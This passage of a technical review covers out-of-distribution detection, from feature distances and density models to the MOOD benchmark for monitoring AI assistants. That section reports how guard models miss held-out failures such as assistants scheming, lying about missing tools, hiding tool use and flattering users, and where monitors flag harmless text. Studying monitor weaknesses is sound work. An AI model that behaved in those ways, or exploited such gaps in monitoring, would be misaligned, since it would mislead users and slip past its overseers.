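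The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clouds would produce class probabilities of exactly the form that softmax gives. That makes the assumption plausible but doesn't prove it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) ran a standard statistical test on a network's features and found that no class was Gaussian.

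Their own detector makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It divides each feature vector by its length, so that only the direction matters, and stores the vectors of all the training images. A new image's score is the distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. With k = 50, the value they chose for CIFAR-10, a few odd training images can't make an otherwise empty region look familiar.

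Sun and colleagues compared the two detectors and the energy score on one network trained on CIFAR-10. These are the miss rates at 5% false alarms:

| Novel images | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 9% | 28% | 54% |
| iSUN scenes | 6% | 25% | 28% |
| Textures | 23% | 27% | 55% |
| LSUN scenes | 68% | 19% | 10% |
| Places365 scenes | 84% | 48% | 43% |
| Average | 38% | 29% | 38% |

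The nearest-neighbour detector has the best average, mostly because it has no disastrous result. Mahalanobis is the best of the three on house numbers, textures and one set of scenes, and the worst on the other two sets of scenes. Its 68% for LSUN is far from the 9% that Lee and colleagues reported with a different network and different normal data. As in the tests by Noda and colleagues, a good score on one kind of novelty does little to predict the score on another.

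Some of the failures occur because the Mahalanobis score often depends heavily on the length of the feature vector, so novel inputs with short vectors pass as normal (*Mahalanobis++*, 2025). Dividing each vector by its length before scoring, as the nearest-neighbour detector does, catches many of these inputs.

Lee and colleagues also improved their detector by adding distances measured in earlier layers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the novel data, the detector missed 45% of the novel images when it used only the final layer. Combining all layers cut this to 9%, and also nudging each image slightly towards its nearest class before scoring cut it to 4%. The gain from earlier layers suggests that the final features had lost information needed for detection.

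### What training throws away

A network can give novel inputs nearly the same features as familiar ones, and no distance measure on those features can then separate them. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) named this problem feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

They explain the cause with a toy problem. Two measurements, x₁ and x₂, both follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of x₁, apart from an occasional random flip. The best classifier uses only x₁, so training does not reward a network for representing x₂. In the input (1, 1000), x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from the mean, but a network that ignores x₂ gives this input the same features as (1, 0).

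Ignoring x₂ is a mistake if it is a patient's test result that a doctor would want to know, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data are identical in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the network should ignore x₂.

Li and colleagues produced the same effect with photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can separate cats from trucks by fur or legs, which dogs also have, so it did not need to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

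Test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) describes two small networks trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points. They were equally accurate, but one gave strongly correlated features to both classes.

Narrow training data seem to worsen the collapse. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that training a classifier on a single domain causes a particularly severe drop in the rank of its features (the number of independent directions in which they vary). A novel input then has fewer ways to look different.

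Feature collapse also has a benefit under drift. A classifier that ignores colour balance will keep working when new cameras change the colour balance, and its distance detector won't raise false alarms. Collapse causes harm only when the discarded information later turns out to matter.

### Directions that nobody can choose in advance

Li and colleagues measured how much of the information needed to tell normal images from novel ones is missing from the features of larger networks. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet and three sets of novel images: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and the plants and animals of the iNaturalist collection. For each combination of classifier and image set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier given labelled features from both normal and novel images, as they had done with DINOv2. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two.

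They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. Strictly, that is true only of linear boundaries, and a curved one might do better. The result is still discouraging, because a detector trained without novel examples is unlikely to find a better boundary than a classifier trained on thousands of them.

A second source of error is easier to reduce in principle. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the normal and novel features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, choosing the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its best AUROC on each novel set. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it nearly closed the gap to the oracle.

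A calculation shows why using fewer directions can help so much. Suppose the rescaled features of normal inputs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction, and a new class differs from them by 3 standard deviations in only one direction. The score sums the squared distances over the directions it uses. With a threshold set for 5% false alarms, the last column shows what happens if normal inputs drift by the same amount in that direction.

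| Directions in the score | AUROC for the new class | False alarms after ordinary inputs drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 85% |
| 32 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 512 | 0.58 | 9% |

Each extra direction adds random variation to the score and no information about this particular novelty, so a detector that concentrates on the right direction is much better at finding the new class. But harmless drift in that direction ruins this detector in particular, because it cannot distinguish a new class from an old class that has moved.

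The best directions also depend on the kind of novelty. With one of the vision transformers, using the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector significantly worse at spotting textures and iNaturalist pictures. Variants of the Mahalanobis score designed to give less weight to irrelevant directions, using only normal data, did not solve the problem.

The rescaling that defines the Mahalanobis distance can make detection worse. Lee and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance beat the Euclidean distance when CIFAR-10 was the normal data. But when Li and colleagues gradually replaced the covariance matrix of ImageNet features with one that treats all directions alike, detection steadily improved, even though the Gaussian model fitted the normal data less and less well. The covariance matrix describes how normal inputs vary, and novel inputs need not differ from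 them in the directions where normal inputs vary little.

For a detector meant to last decades, these results are worse than a low average would be. A team can tune its detector on the novelties of the past few years and see a real improvement, but the world may then change in directions that the tuning removed. Keeping all the directions protects against that but weakens the signal for every kind of novelty. Nobody can know in advance which directions will matter, and the experiments suggest that keeping the wrong ones can work less well than keeping them all.

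### Training a network to keep its distances

Instead of choosing among the surviving features, a designer can try to stop training from discarding them. Van Amersfoort and colleagues built a network for this called DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification). It has no softmax layer. Each class has a centre e_c in feature space, which follows a moving average of the features of its training examples, and the network's output for class c is

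K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

where W_c is a learned matrix for that class, n is the length of e_c and σ sets the scale. The output is 1 when the transformed features sit exactly on the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. An input far from every centre gets a low value for every class, which softmax cannot express because its probabilities must add up to one.

This alone doesn't prevent collapse, since training still rewards the network for ignoring whatever the labels don't need. DUQ therefore adds a gradient penalty to the training objective:

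λ (‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c(x)‖² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The penalty grows when the gradient is too large or too small. A one-sided version, which penalized only large gradients, gave poor results. This makes sense, because a network that gives every input the same features has a gradient of zero and would incur no penalty.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues admit that they can't fully explain why the two-sided version works. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and at each point the gradient of a single output gives one direction in that 3,072-dimensional space. The penalty keeps the network sensitive in that direction but has no effect at right angles to it, so collapse remains possible in the other 3,071 dimensions. On simple two-dimensional data, DUQ was confident only near its training points, whereas an ensemble was also confident far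 from them.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, start from an explicit condition on the whole network. Let h(x) be the features. For any two inputs x and x′, they want

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖

with L₁ above zero. The left side rules out collapse, because different inputs must keep some distance between them. The right side stops tiny changes in the input from having huge effects. Mathematicians call such a function bi-Lipschitz.

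Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), obtains this from the way many modern networks are built. A residual block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, so it computes x + g(x). Suppose g can never stretch a distance by more than a factor α, which is less than 1. Two inputs start ‖x − x′‖ apart, and the corrections can bring them closer by at most α‖x − x′‖. At least (1 − α)‖x − x′‖ of the distance must survive. With n such blocks in a row,

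L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ

SNGP uses spectral normalization to keep α small. After each training step, it estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If the norm exceeds a chosen limit, SNGP scales the matrix down so that its norm equals the limit. SNGP also replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty rises towards a maximum as an input's features move away from those of the training data.

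The guarantee excludes exact collapse but allows near-collapse, which is just as damaging in practice. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, L₁ is about 0.001 and L₂ about 58, so two inputs could end up a thousandth of their original distance apart without breaking the condition. A difference that small would barely affect a detector's output.

Other researchers doubt that limits on stretching are the right tool. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, cite a theorem showing that, for Gaussian inputs, the less a function can stretch distances, the more tightly its outputs cluster around their average. A strict upper limit may thus encourage the collapse that the lower limit is meant to prevent. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) credits most of the protection to residual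 connections, which many ordinary networks already have, and finds no significant improvement in detection on more complex tasks.

SNGP nevertheless did well in the tests in its own paper. One test used requests to a chatbot that covered 150 services and treated requests for anything else as novel inputs. An ordinary language model had an AUROC of 0.897. Adding only spectral normalization, which helps preserve distances, raised it to 0.922, and adding only the Gaussian process, which measures them, raised it to 0.941. Using both raised it to 0.969, so each contributed in this test.

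### Sunset and rain

Most of these tests compare one fixed set of normal inputs with one fixed set of novel ones. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) increased the shift in steps, which is closer to drift. They corrupted CIFAR images in 15 ways, each at five levels. They also trained a network to label every pixel in simulated driving scenes with the sun directly overhead, then tested it as the sun sank below the horizon and the rain grew heavier.

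The study tested whether high uncertainty goes with wrong answers. Its AUROC is therefore the chance that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one, and does not directly measure how well the score separates novel inputs from normal ones. Each AUROC value pools all levels of shift, including no shift.

| Score | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving simulator |
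|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | training failed | training failed |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

Softmax entropy is a confidence score that measures how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes. DDU, from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), applies spectral normalization and then fits Gaussians to the features, so it is a close relative of the Mahalanobis detector. DDU did worst in every column. In the simulator, its score fell below 0.5, so the network was slightly more likely to be wrong about the pixels that DDU scored as most familiar.

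That last figure is strange. The network presumably made more mistakes in the dark and the rain, so even a score that only rose as conditions got worse should have beaten 0.5. DDU's score apparently didn't rise that way. Dim pictures might produce short feature vectors, which would fit the problem that *Mahalanobis++* describes, but this is a guess.

The test measures something DDU was not built to provide, since an unfamiliar input can still get the right label. Postels and colleagues found that methods like DDU remained competitive at detecting novel images. Their explanation is that features contain much besides the evidence for a label, so distance in feature space is a poor guide to whether the label is correct. SNGP, which takes its uncertainty from its predictions, beat softmax entropy on the corrupted photographs and matched it in the simulator.

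Postels and colleagues also varied the strength of the protection against collapse, using handwritten digits rotated in steps of 20 degrees. For DUQ, a stronger gradient penalty went with worse results (a correlation of −0.83), whereas it should have helped if feature collapse were the main obstacle. They suspect that the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images has little to do with how different their contents are, so preserving that distance in the network's features would be the wrong goal.

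### Tight clusters

Training also affects how tightly the features of each known class cluster. CenterLoss, a common addition to the training objective, pulls every input's features towards the centre of its class. Ray (2026) reports in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that this hurts detection. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the average AUROC over three novel sets was 0.9366 with CenterLoss and 0.9483 without it.

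The evidence for this is weak because the comparison used only one training run of each kind. When Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five random starting points, the AUROC ranged from 0.9209 to 0.9448, with a standard deviation of 0.0085. The difference of 0.0117 between the two compared runs could easily be chance.

Ray's other finding rests on a much larger gap, between an average AUROC of 0.9483 for the full detector and 0.679 for the plain Mahalanobis score. The full detector combines features from an early and a late layer, divides them by their length and calculates the Mahalanobis distance. A small extra network merges this distance with two other signals. Part of the gap may come from the underlying classifier, which was 93% accurate in Ray's detector and 87% accurate for the plain score.

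Ray trained the small final network on random noise and on 5,000 pictures of house numbers. House numbers are also one of the test sets, though Ray tested on different pictures. Including them in training made little difference. A version trained on noise alone averaged 0.9377, and an otherwise identical version trained on both averaged 0.9366. Using two layers instead of one raised the average by only about 0.01, again in single runs. Lee and colleagues also found a gain from using earlier layers, though theirs was much larger.

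Other work contradicts the claim that tight clusters are harmful. Sun and colleagues cut their detector's average miss rate from 29% to 11% by using a training method that draws images of the same class together. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) study neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink onto a single point late in training. They also find that tighter clusters improve detection.

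*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes neural collapse, in which inputs of the same known class cluster tightly, from feature collapse, in which any different inputs can land in the same place, so that a dog may end up among the cats. Tight clusters make novel inputs easier to detect when they land between clusters, but tightening a cluster doesn't help with inputs that land on it and may make them harder to detect. This could explain why the studies disagree, since they use different networks and novel images.

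Harun and colleagues also find that tighter clusters improve detection but make the features less useful for handling data from new distributions. Outlier exposure involved a similar trade-off, which matters because a system facing drift needs both abilities. Harun and colleagues encourage collapse in some layers and discourage it in others, and report that this improves both.

### Exposed by drift

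Drift cannot make the features of a frozen network collapse any further, because training determines which differences between inputs the network keeps, and its weights don't change afterwards. The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks already couldn't distinguish dogs from those classes when its training ended, but this caused no errors until it was given a picture of a dog.

Drift changes how often the weakness matters. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' toy problem, suppose x₂ moves by 0.1 standard deviations a year. After thirty years it has moved by 3 standard deviations, but the novelty score has not changed. This insensitivity is harmless, even desirable, while x₂ remains irrelevant, but it makes the detector miss a new class that differs from the old ones only in x₂. Drift in a direction that the network did keep causes more false alarms instead, as in the calculation with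 32 directions.

A frozen detector could therefore miss more over the decades as more new things fall into its blind spots, or its misses could stay level if most new things look obviously different. None of these experiments covered a long enough period to show which is more likely. Either way, as with the frozen confidence detectors, the errors would not compound inside the detector.

Maintenance helps only if it reaches the features. Lee and colleagues offer a cheap way to add a class later without retraining the network. The operator collects labelled examples, calculates their average features μ_new and their covariance Σ_new, and updates the shared matrix for the C existing classes:

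Σ ← [C/(C + 1)] Σ + [1/(C + 1)] Σ_new

This works well when the old features already separate the new class from the others. But if the network gives dogs the same features as cats, the new average lands among the cats, and adding more labelled dogs can't recover the information the network discarded. Retraining the whole network with dogs as a fourth class would require it to distinguish dogs from cats, but not from wolves.

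## Density models that rate strange inputs as normal

A classifier may discard any information its labels don't require, but a density model learns without labels how probable whole inputs are. Its score, −log p(x), is the only one of the four that refers directly to the distribution of the inputs. In tests on photographs, density models often rate novel images as more normal than their own training data, although a model that had correctly learned the distribution of cats, trucks and aeroplanes should rate a dog as improbable.

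### House numbers and photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, an image generator that can calculate the density of any picture, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They then scored pictures of house numbers, which the model had never seen. They give the score in bits per dimension,

−log₂ p(x) / D

where D is the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10). A higher number means more novel. They also trained a model on small pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits.

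| Training images | Score of normal test images | Score of novel images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

Both rankings are backwards. The gap of about one bit per value adds up to 3,300 bits over 3,072 values, so the model's density for a typical house number is about 2³³⁰⁰ times its density for a typical photograph. The whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted, not just the scores of a few odd images. A threshold set for 5% false alarms would let nearly all the house numbers pass.

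The same thing happened with models trained on celebrity faces and on ImageNet. It also happened with PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and with a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density, so the effect does not run in both directions.

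### Why plain images get high densities

Glow is a normalizing flow, a reversible network f that turns each image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training pushes the z of the training images to look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. House numbers did slightly worse than photographs on the first term but much better on the second. When Nalisnick and colleagues rebuilt the network so that the second term was the same for every image, house numbers still had the higher density.

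For that simpler network they could work out roughly why. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but the pixels of house numbers vary less. If the averages are treated as equal, the gap in average log-density is approximately

(1/2σ²) (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

The three numbers are the differences in total pixel variance between the two sets, one for each colour channel. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Since squares can't be negative, house numbers get the higher density whatever the weights are, which helps to explain why the ensemble failed. The formula also implies that fading any image towards grey should raise its density, and it did. Of the images reported for the CIFAR-10 model, those of a single colour scored lowest, at 0.589 bits.

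*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood. The correlation also explains an exception to the pattern of strange inputs being rated as normal, in which a set of traffic-sign images correctly received a lower likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training data. Density models do detect some kinds of novel input, especially those more complex than their training data.

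The way flows work explains why simplicity counts for so much. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, examined the coupling layers from which many flows are built. Each layer divides the pixels into two groups, often like the squares of a chessboard, and uses one group to transform the other:

new value = (old value + t) · exp(s)

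A small network calculates t and s from the pixels left unchanged. Large values of s raise the density through the stretching term, which is the sum of the s's. But they also magnify whatever t leaves of the old value, which lowers the Gaussian term. A large s therefore gives a net increase in density only where t nearly cancels the old value, which requires the layer to predict the pixel from its neighbours.

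Neighbouring pixels are alike in almost every picture, so a flow trained only on clothing could predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit about as well as those of a shirt. When Kirichenko and colleagues hid half of the image instead, the flow should not have been able to guess from neighbours, but its later layers still reconstructed the hidden half because earlier layers had encoded it in the visible half. Restricting the small networks so that they passed on less detail reversed the ranking of clothing and digits. It also improved the ranking of faces and house numbers, but the flow still assigned slightly higher density to house numbers.

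In *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) attribute the problem partly to the single Gaussian at the end of the network, since real data often form several clusters. A mixture of distributions lowered the density assigned to novel images in both pairs in the table above.

Another group of explanations is based on estimation error, meaning that the learned density differs from the true one. The true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs presumably gives house numbers almost no probability, so a model that gives them a high density must be wrong about them. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any density and any finite set of other images, there is a second density that agrees with the first on every training image and is as high as one likes on the others. Both densities give the training data the same likelihood, so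 which one likelihood training finds depends on the design of the network.

These accounts are mostly compatible. Estimation error makes the mistake possible, and the model's tendency to assign higher density to images with predictable pixels determines which images it wrongly rates as normal. The flow does have the capacity to tell the two sets apart. Kirichenko and colleagues easily trained one to raise the density of photographs and lower that of house numbers, but this training requires examples of the novel data in advance.

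### The densest image is almost never drawn

High density can also mislead when the model is right. A standard Gaussian in d dimensions is densest at its centre, but there is very little space near the centre and the space available at distance r grows in proportion to r^(d−1). The chance of drawing a point at distance r is therefore proportional to

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2)

which is largest at r = √(d−1). With 3,072 dimensions, that is 55.4, and more than 99.9% of draws lie between 53 and 58. The density at the centre is about e¹⁵³⁶ times higher than at those distances, yet nobody would ever draw a point close to it. In the same way, the likeliest single result of 3,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 3,000 heads.

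Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that house numbers are like the centre of the Gaussian. The model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like them, although it rates them so highly. They therefore proposed to flag inputs whose density is unusual in either direction. For a batch of M inputs, the score is

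s = |(1/M) Σ_m −log p(x_m) − H|

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. They set the threshold by resampling batches of held-out normal images, aiming for 1% false alarms. The table gives the share of all-novel batches that the test flagged with Glow.

| Training images | Novel images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
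| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing | Letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test failed on some pairs of datasets. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each batch held 150 images. A model trained on celebrity faces gave the CIFAR photographs almost exactly the same densities as new faces, so no threshold on density, one-sided or two-sided, could separate them.

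Kirichenko and colleagues object that real inputs rarely arrive in batches that are all normal or all novel. A single house number among 24 photographs changes the batch average by only a twenty-fifth of the gap. The test is therefore poor at finding rare novelties, but it is well suited to detecting drift, which moves the whole stream of inputs at once.

The two rules respond very differently to drift. In a hypothetical example, each image consists of 3,072 independent Gaussian values, and a model that describes their distribution perfectly scores one image at a time. Each rule's threshold is set for 5% false alarms, and then the spread of every value changes slightly.

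| Change in spread | False alarms, low density only | False alarms, typicality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% narrower | almost none | 98% |
| 1% narrower | 0.7% | 12% |
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 1% wider | 20% | 13% |
| 5% wider | 98% | 97% |

Tiny changes matter because they add up over thousands of values. Real pixels are correlated, so a real detector would be less sensitive than this, but the direction of the effect should be the same. If new cameras produced smoother pictures, a detector that flags only low density would raise fewer alarms every year while it missed more strange inputs. The typicality test would flag the smoother pictures, but it wouldn't show whether they contained anything new. As with the other frozen detectors, the errors don't compound under either rule.

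### A perfect density still depends on the units

Suppose that someone solved the estimation problem completely. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the density would still not say which inputs are anomalous, because it depends on how the data are written down. If f is a reversible change of coordinates on a single quantity, then

density of f(x) = density of x / |f′(x)|

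Suppose the median waiting time is one minute and the natural logarithm of the wait in minutes follows a standard Gaussian. Only one wait in 730 is as short as three seconds, while one in 15 lasts at least four and a half minutes. The density at three seconds is three times the density at four and a half minutes if waits are measured in minutes, but only 1/29 of it if they are measured in log-minutes. Two perfect models of the same waits can therefore rank different waits as stranger because they use different scales.

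Le Lan and Dinh show that the problem is general. Under mild conditions, every distribution has a change of coordinates that makes it uniform, so that all inputs have the same density. Other changes can rank the inputs by density in almost any order. The typicality test fails too, because every input is exactly typical under the uniform distribution. They conclude that anyone who uses density to find anomalies is assuming, without stating it, that the chosen coordinates are the right ones.

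Density can still be useful in ordinary coordinates, but their argument implies that its success there depends on which coordinates somebody chose. Some choices are clearly better than others. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from an image classifier instead of on pixels. Flows trained on the features of faces or of house numbers then detected the other image sets almost perfectly, although a flow trained on CIFAR-10 features had an AUROC of only 0.73 against house numbers. Flows trained on tables of measurements, whose columns already have a meaning, also gave normal data higher density than anomalies. However, a density model trained on a classifier's features inherits any feature collapse in the classifier.

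Li and colleagues extend the criticism to the idea of typicality. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a point whose coordinates are all exactly 1 lies at a distance of √3072 from the centre, so the typicality test accepts it. But the average coordinate of a random draw is almost always within 0.06 of zero, so by that measure the point is far outside the normal range. The test also rejects the centre, even though its average coordinate is ordinary. Any typicality test is based on a particular property, and an input may be novel in a different one.

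In their example of a thousand dog breeds and ten cat breeds, a model that learns the frequency of each breed correctly may rate any dog a hundred times stranger than any cat, simply because dogs divide into more breeds. Those ratings don't help someone who wants to detect birds. This matters for a system that lasts decades because new subtypes of familiar things keep appearing, and a detailed density model would flag them along with the real novelties.

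### Ratios, better models and diffusion

A repair proposed by Ren and colleagues compares two densities. As Kirichenko and colleagues describe it, Ren and colleagues blame the failures on image backgrounds, which dominate the likelihood, and they train a second model on the background alone. The score becomes

s(x) = log p_background(x) − log p(x)

Patches of flat colour raise both densities, so their effect largely cancels in the ratio. The dependence on coordinates also cancels, because a change of units divides both densities by the same factor.

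Li and colleagues give a reason to expect a ratio to work better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is novel are proportional to p(x | novel) / p(x | normal), and a density model supplies only the denominator. The numerator requires a description of novel inputs. A background model is an assumed description, like the auxiliary image set in outlier exposure, and it can go out of date in the same way. The complexity paper instead corrects the likelihood for each image's complexity, and reports results that match or beat the best detectors of its time. This correction also relies on an assumption, that novel inputs won't differ from normal ones mainly in complexity.

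Without a model of the novel inputs, improving the density model of normal inputs may not improve detection. Li and colleagues illustrate this with normal inputs drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and novel ones from a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the normal inputs gives an AUROC of about 0.86, because it rates −2 and 2 as equally strange. A model with its mean far below zero fits the normal inputs very badly, but it reaches 0.92 because it ranks larger values as stranger.

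The same conflict appeared in real networks. As flows trained on celebrity faces improved at modelling faces, they at first got better at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs and then got worse. A team that updates a density detector by retraining it for the best likelihood therefore can't assume detection will improve too.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, which was trained on ImageNet and produces excellent pictures. They added noise to images and scored each image by how badly the model removed it. This method detected iNaturalist pictures reasonably well but failed badly on close-up textures, because the model often restored noisy textures accurately although it had never trained on them. Like the flows, it had apparently learned skills that apply to images in general.

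### Perplexity in language models

Language models also calculate probabilities. They predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, and the perplexity of a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

The logarithm of perplexity is the density score divided by the length of the text. Le Lan and Dinh's argument doesn't apply directly, because it concerns continuous inputs and tokens are discrete. But high perplexity still doesn't distinguish rare inputs from novel ones, since an unusual name can raise it as much as an unusual situation.

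*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perplexity and other novelty scores can help to monitor AI assistants. Developers often use a guard model, a classifier that estimates the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one they haven't been trained on. For their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and kept seven kinds of failure out of the training set. The underlying language models' original training data may still have included text about such failures.

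They tried four types of novelty detector: ensembles of guard models, perplexity, Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's internal features, and a language model instructed to rate its own uncertainty. The ensembles replaced the single guard model. To combine a guard model with one of the others, they added the scores,

s(x) = guard score + λ · novelty score

and chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught. All thresholds allowed 1% false alarms on familiar safe conversations. The table gives the recall, which is 100% minus the miss rate, for guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with nine billion parameters.

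| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
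| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar kinds of failure | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |

Feng and colleagues summarize this as a rise in average recall from 39% to 45%. (Their main results give 45.7% for the full combination and an appendix gives 44.8%.) That average includes the familiar failures in the last row, which the guard model already caught. Over the seven new kinds alone, recall rises from 31% to 39%, so the best combination still misses about three in five of the new failures. It catches almost none of the deception about tools or the insecure code.

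Perplexity failed on the tool conversations because it averages over every token. An assistant that flatters a user chooses unusual words throughout, but one that misreports a tool call may write only a few unexpected tokens in an otherwise ordinary conversation. If ten tokens out of 500 are strange, the other 490 keep the average close to normal. A detector that scored each conversation by its strangest passage might do better, though it would probably also flag more harmless oddities.

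How well the Mahalanobis score worked depended on which model the features came from. With features from the original language model instead of the guard model, average recall was barely higher than the guard's alone. In a larger guard model, the features of familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe, and the distance score helped least with new failures that fell on the same line. Feng and colleagues' explanation amounts to feature collapse.

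An ensemble of five guard models averaged 37.1%, slightly worse than a single model, because its members' scores were highly correlated. This agrees with the image experiments on ensembles. A language model's rating of its own uncertainty caught only 10.3% by itself, but adding it to the guard model's score raised the average to 41.2%.

Larger guard models generally did better, but adding a detector helped more reliably. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average recall of the guard model alone rose from 29.3% with 1.5 billion parameters to 36.0% with 32 billion. Adding both detectors to the smallest model raised its recall to 36.7%, slightly above that of the largest model alone. In the Gemma family, the guard model with both detectors did worse with 27 billion parameters than with 9 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

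Training on more kinds of failure was another partial remedy. Guard models were retrained on six of the seven failures and tested on the seventh. Compared with pooling the catches of guard models that had each trained on one extra failure, this clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use but made little difference for most of the others. Developers therefore can't rely on training with past failures to catch new kinds.

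The main drawback was that the detectors flagged harmless conversations that were unfamiliar. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added, although both thresholds still gave 1% false alarms on familiar conversations. A frozen monitor that used Mahalanobis distance would flag nearly all conversations from any new group of users if they looked as different as these.

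Adding just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data behind the distance score cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left average recall at 44.8%. This probably worked because the original data hardly varied in the direction of Swahili, so a few examples were enough to widen the normal range there. But someone first had to notice the alarms and confirm that the conversations were harmless. Over decades a monitor would need many such additions, each widening the range of what counts as normal, and one successful addition can't show whether recall would fall after a hundred.

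## Ten years of university network traffic

Researchers chose most of the shifts discussed so far, such as a translation into Swahili or a simulated sunset. In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) tested eleven anomaly detectors on real changes in network traffic, recorded at Kyoto University from November 2006 to December 2015. They trained each detector on traffic from 2006 to 2010 and did not update it afterwards. By 2014, every detector that had started out well was performing at or below chance.

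### Honeypots and one ordinary server

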